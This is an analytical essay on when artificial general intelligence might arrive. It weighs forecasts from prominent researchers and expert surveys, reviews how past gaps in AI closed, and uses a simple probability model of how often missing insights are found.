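In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell describes a World Economic Forum meeting at which someone asked him when superintelligent AI might arrive. *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?* (Dihal, 2020) says Russell guessed it would arrive within his children's lifetime and said this was strictly off the record. The *Daily Telegraph* published his remarks less than two hours later. The *NZ Herald* takes the guess to mean the next 70 or 80 years, and adds that Russell thinks he is probably wrong.

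His more recent estimate seems much shorter. In January 2026 he told Handelsblatt (2026) that reasoning models are closer to AGI than plain language models but probably still need new ideas, which he declined to name. His gut feeling was a 25% chance that the breakthroughs would come before the investment bubble bursts, but he didn't say when that would be. If the bubble lasts five years and the yearly chance of success stays the same, the chance of success within twenty years is 68%.

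Russell's reasons are open to dispute. He described reasoning models as language models combined with classical algorithms that work through many possible steps, but DeepSeek's R1 learned to write long solutions without a separate search program. In a February podcast summarised in Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell* (2026), he said the field has trained circuits since 2012, and that programs are far more expressive than circuits. That is a good objection to a network that must answer in one pass, but Merrill and Sabharwal's theorems weaken it for a network that writes out its steps.

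In March 2024, LeCun said it would take "at least a decade and probably much more" to get world models, memory and planning to work together and then add learned hierarchy (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). That October, *Meta’s AI chief says world models are key to ‘human-level AI’* (2024) reported his estimate as a decade or so. Soon after OpenAI announced its o3 model, he told a panel that AGI was several years away but not decades, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief LeCun says next-gen AI needs emotions to set goals*.

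By April 2026 he sounded more cautious again. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that within five years, at the very best, researchers might be convinced they are on a good path. He added that AI has turned out harder than expected throughout its 70 years. This is compatible with the estimate of a decade, but if researchers are only sure of the path in 2031, they will have just three years to reach the goal by 2034.

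Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has changed his list of what is missing. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* quotes him in January 2025 listing reasoning, hierarchical planning and long-term memory as missing. A year later he told Big Technology that AGI might need "one or two more big breakthroughs", such as continual learning (learning that continues after training ends), better memory, and better long-term reasoning and planning. The later list mentions only long-term reasoning, while the earlier one included reasoning in general.

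Hassabis's predicted dates for AGI have moved less. At Davos in January 2026 he gave it a 50% chance of arriving by the end of the decade, according to Stellar Moments. Later that year Leodex's *Google DeepMind CEO* reported his estimate as 2030, plus or minus a year, and The AI Corner's *Demis Hassabis Says AGI Arrives in 2 to 5 Years* reported a range of two to five years. These estimates overlap, so they are weak evidence that he changed his mind.

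*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, called 2012 to 2020 an age of research, 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and the years from 2026 another age of research, give or take a few years. He thinks AI systems lack the human ability to generalise from little experience. He told the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, that a system able to learn as well as a person was five to twenty years away.

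A month earlier Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had said on the same podcast that AGI was about a decade away. He thought current agents lacked continual learning and could not yet use computers well enough, among other weaknesses. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, has long argued that language models adapt poorly to new problems and need to be combined with a search for programs. In 2025 he said his own estimate had fallen from about ten years to about five because models had begun to adapt.

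These estimates mostly fall between five and twenty years. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because these people know one another's arguments and several have a stake in the answer. LeCun, Sutskever and Chollet have all founded companies to look for the missing ideas. A forecast of about a decade helps such companies, because it is soon enough to interest investors but still far enough away to justify a new approach.

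### What the surveys asked

Surveys depend less on a few famous people, but the wording of the questions can change the answers by decades.

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report on the future of AI research, with a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Among respondents, 76% said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They weren't asked for a date, and they had to decide for themselves whether "current approaches" included the new training behind reasoning models, which had barely spread when the report came out.

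In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, in a study for the research group AI Impacts. They asked some participants when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that science continued without major disruption. The combined forecast reached 50% in 2047, compared with 2060 in the survey a year earlier. They asked others when machines could fully take over every occupation, and that forecast reached 50% only in 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap suggests that many researchers don't have a settled forecast.

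The Forecasting Research Institute questioned its expert panel in April and May 2026. It used a demanding definition of AGI, requiring a system to be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If AGI arrives by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. People often quote 2050 without the condition. Combining the 80% and 2050 medians gives a rough estimate of a 40% chance by 2050.

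Forecasters have recently underestimated how fast AI would progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the same institute, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance and experts an 8.6% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI did so in July of that year. The institute now says that benchmark results suggest its median expert still substantially underestimates progress. This is a reason to expect earlier dates than the forecasts give, but only if progress on benchmarks carries over to abilities the benchmarks don't measure.

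### The argument for decades

Someone can accept that ideas are missing and still expect researchers to find them within decades. The argument is that brains already do what machines cannot, so a solution exists; that far more people are now looking for it, with far more money; that researchers have closed such gaps before; and that AI systems now help with the research.

The existence of brains is the strongest reason to think the missing ideas can be found. Russell asks what evidence could show that no physically possible arrangement of atoms can outperform a brain. But we can't infer from this how soon the ideas will be found. People could always see from birds that flight was possible, yet the first powered airplane flew only in 1903.

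Reproducing the brain's solution might also need better hardware. LeCun estimated in 2024 that matching a brain's computing power would take 100,000 to a million graphics chips, each using half a kilowatt to a kilowatt. The low end of that estimate is 50 megawatts, two million times the 25 watts a brain uses. Data centres of that size now exist, so hardware may make such a system expensive without preventing anyone from finding out how to build it.

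Russell quotes John McCarthy, a founder of the field, who said in 1977 that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. McCarthy expected that to take between five and 500 years. Russell estimates that companies will invest about $3 trillion in AI from 2026 to 2028, about 50 times the cost of the Manhattan Project, but he complains that nearly all of them follow the same strategy. He compares them to engineers who see a steam generator the size of a living room and simply make it bigger until it can power a city.

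Adding researchers also doesn't produce proportionally more ideas. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving at a similar rate because the industry kept hiring more researchers. If ideas in AI also get harder to find, growing investment may only keep the rate of discovery steady. Secrecy could slow discovery further. LeCun and Manyika discuss this, and LeCun says a problem this hard needs the whole scientific community and won't be solved by a small team working in secret.

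AI assistance could affect how soon missing ideas are found more than money does. OpenAI's automated research intern already does well-defined tasks, but finding a missing idea about hierarchy isn't a well-defined task. According to Stellar Moments, Hassabis told Bloomberg that finding the right question is often much harder than finding the answer, and that current systems can't do it. LeCun expects that AI will work like a staff of diligent research assistants for a long time, while scientists decide what to study.

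Suppose researchers spend 30% of their time deciding what to try and 70% trying it. If AI makes the second part ten times faster and leaves the first unchanged, a project takes 0.30 + 0.07 = 0.37 of its former time, so research goes about 2.7 times as fast rather than ten. This limit would disappear if AI also became good at deciding what to try. But expecting AI to find the missing ideas would then be partly circular, because a machine that can invent them may already be able to do much of the reasoning they were thought necessary for.

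### The record of missing ingredients

The premise that past gaps have closed needs the most care, because people have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic about AI. In 1957, the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that machines would handle the full range of problems that the human mind can "in a visible future". They also expected a computer to become world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

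Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made the opposite mistake in 1969. They proved that networks with one trained layer cannot learn certain simple distinctions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is on, and they doubted that adding layers would help much. They were right that something was missing. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a practical way to train several layers, but deep networks took another 26 years to take over image recognition. LeCun says people don't realise that an idea can take five to thirty years to change an industry, and gives deep learning as his example.

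LeCun has misjudged what a known idea could do. In a January 2022 interview, he said that a model trained only on text, however powerful, would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Language models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. He also says he was surprised that simple prediction worked so well for text, because he had expected learning by prediction to succeed first with video. In 2024 he said his group had worked on video for ten years and had made significant progress only in the last two or three.

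More recent gaps have varied just as much. Language models were poor at formal planning in 2022, but by 2026 the best one was about as good as a leading classical planner.

Learning useful subgoals has been an open problem since the 1990s. Peter Dayan and Hinton proposed a system in 1993 in which learned managers set tasks for the level below, and the options framework followed in 1999. In 2017 Pierre-Luc Bacon and colleagues presented the option-critic, a method that learned options from reward. Without extra constraints, its options tended to shrink to single actions, or one option tended to take over the whole task. LeCun said in March 2024 that there had been "zero demonstration" of hierarchical planning in which a system had learned the levels of representation it needed. The two-level robot planner of 2026 is a small, partial demonstration of this.

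Bouchard (2025), in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, puts hierarchical planning first among six unsolved problems and says language models have made no progress on any of them. One of his examples is AlphaStar, a StarCraft II program that could not learn from scratch and first had to imitate 971,000 human games. Bouchard connects this with hierarchical planning, but a beginner that plays at random also rarely wins, so it gets little reward to learn from whether or not it can plan hierarchically. The claim of no progress is also hard to reconcile with software agents that complete a day's work without anyone breaking it into steps for them.

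People can argue for short timelines by picking formal planning as their example, or for long ones by picking subgoals. Scoring every item on a list published in advance would be fairer. One possible list is the four missing breakthroughs Russell gave in his 2019 interview with getAbstract.

Judging by results, models now understand language well enough that few people would put it at the top of a list of missing ideas. Reasoning models can think longer about harder problems, which is part of what Russell meant by a system's control over its own computations. Planning over long time scales has also improved, since agents complete some tasks that take people many hours. Cumulative learning has changed least, because most models stop learning when their training ends. After seven years, about one of the four gaps has closed, two have partly closed and one remains open. Russell might score them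 differently, since he asked for real rather than superficial understanding of language. Four items are also too few to establish how quickly such gaps close.

### How many ideas, and how often?

A simple model shows what the dispute depends on. Suppose important insights arrive at random, independently of one another, and on average once a decade. If *m* is the number expected in some period, the chance of getting at least *k* is

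P = 1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2! + … + m^(k−1)/(k−1)!).

Over 20 years, *m* is 2. If AI needs three insights, the chance of having enough is 1 − 0.135 × (1 + 2 + 2), or 32%. The table gives the chance in per cent for other cases.

| Insights AI still needs | One every 20 years, over 20 years | One a decade, over 20 years | One every 5 years, over 20 years | One a decade, over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
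| 1 | 63 | 86 | 98 | 99 |
| 2 | 26 | 59 | 91 | 96 |
| 3 | 8 | 32 | 76 | 88 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 5 | 37 | 56 |

If insights arrive at an average of one a decade, the chance of finding all the missing ones within 20 years is 86% if AI needs one and 5% if it needs five. Nobody has measured the number needed or the rate, and people counting insights would first have to agree on whether reasoning models were one. The case for finding them within decades is stronger over 50 years, when the chance is better than half even if five are missing.

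The model can also show whether one person's estimates are consistent. Hassabis thinks AI may need fewer than five further breakthroughs, perhaps only one or two. If it needs two, his estimate of a 50% chance by the end of 2030 requires an important insight about every three years. But insights may not have to come that often, because he also sees a 50% chance that transformers alone will be enough.

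The model leaves out the time it takes to turn an idea into a working system. If that takes ten years, insights have to arrive in the first ten years of a 20-year period. At a rate of one a decade, the chances fall to 63% for one insight, 8% for three and 0.4% for five, as in the table's first column. The model could also underestimate the chances, because some of the necessary ideas may already exist in old papers and lack only data or computing power, as multilayer networks did in the 1990s. AI assistance could also raise the rate over time, which the model keeps constant.

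Someone with no opinion about the number of missing insights might give equal weight to zero, one, three and five. If insights are found at an average rate of one a decade, the chance of finding all the missing ones within 20 years is then 56%. This forecast is moderate only because of the choice of those four numbers.

### None missing, or no way to tell

People who think AI needs no new ideas expect computing power, data and engineering to determine when AGI arrives. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected it within one to two years when he appeared with Hassabis at Davos in January 2026. People who agree with him can point out that sceptics keep having to shorten their lists of what AI can't do without new ideas. Models learned to plan and to prove theorems without anyone first working out how they should do it.

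They also expect AI to speed up its own development. It is uncertain whether AI can do this without human involvement, and Hassabis said at Davos that world models and continual learning would become critical if it can't. A sceptic can add that the recent advances came partly from a change in training, reinforcement learning on checkable problems, and not from scaling alone. If that change counts as an idea, the optimists are relying on such ideas continuing to appear, although they may be easier to find than the word "breakthrough" suggests.

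Others say the number of missing ideas can't be estimated. In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, compares achieving human-level AI to reaching the Moon. Two hundred years ago, he writes, nobody could have argued convincingly about whether chemical rockets would get there, because people didn't know enough about chemical reactions and the Earth's gravity. He concludes that human-level AI is a long way off, that nobody knows how long it will take, and that, in his analogy, winged aircraft certainly won't get there.

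However, not knowing how long it will take to find the missing ideas is a poor reason to think it will take long. We know that wings can't reach the Moon because they need air, but nobody has found an equally clear barrier for present AI methods. The limit on what a transformer can compute in one pass looked like such a barrier, but letting the model write out intermediate steps removes it.

Russell, who also calls breakthroughs unpredictable, likes to cite nuclear energy. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a good reason not to be confident that a breakthrough is far off. But Szilard didn't know of any element that would sustain the reaction, and chemists didn't discover the fission of uranium until December 1938. The first reactor ran four years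 later. Physicists have understood the basic reaction behind fusion power since before the 1950s, but nobody has yet built a fusion power station.
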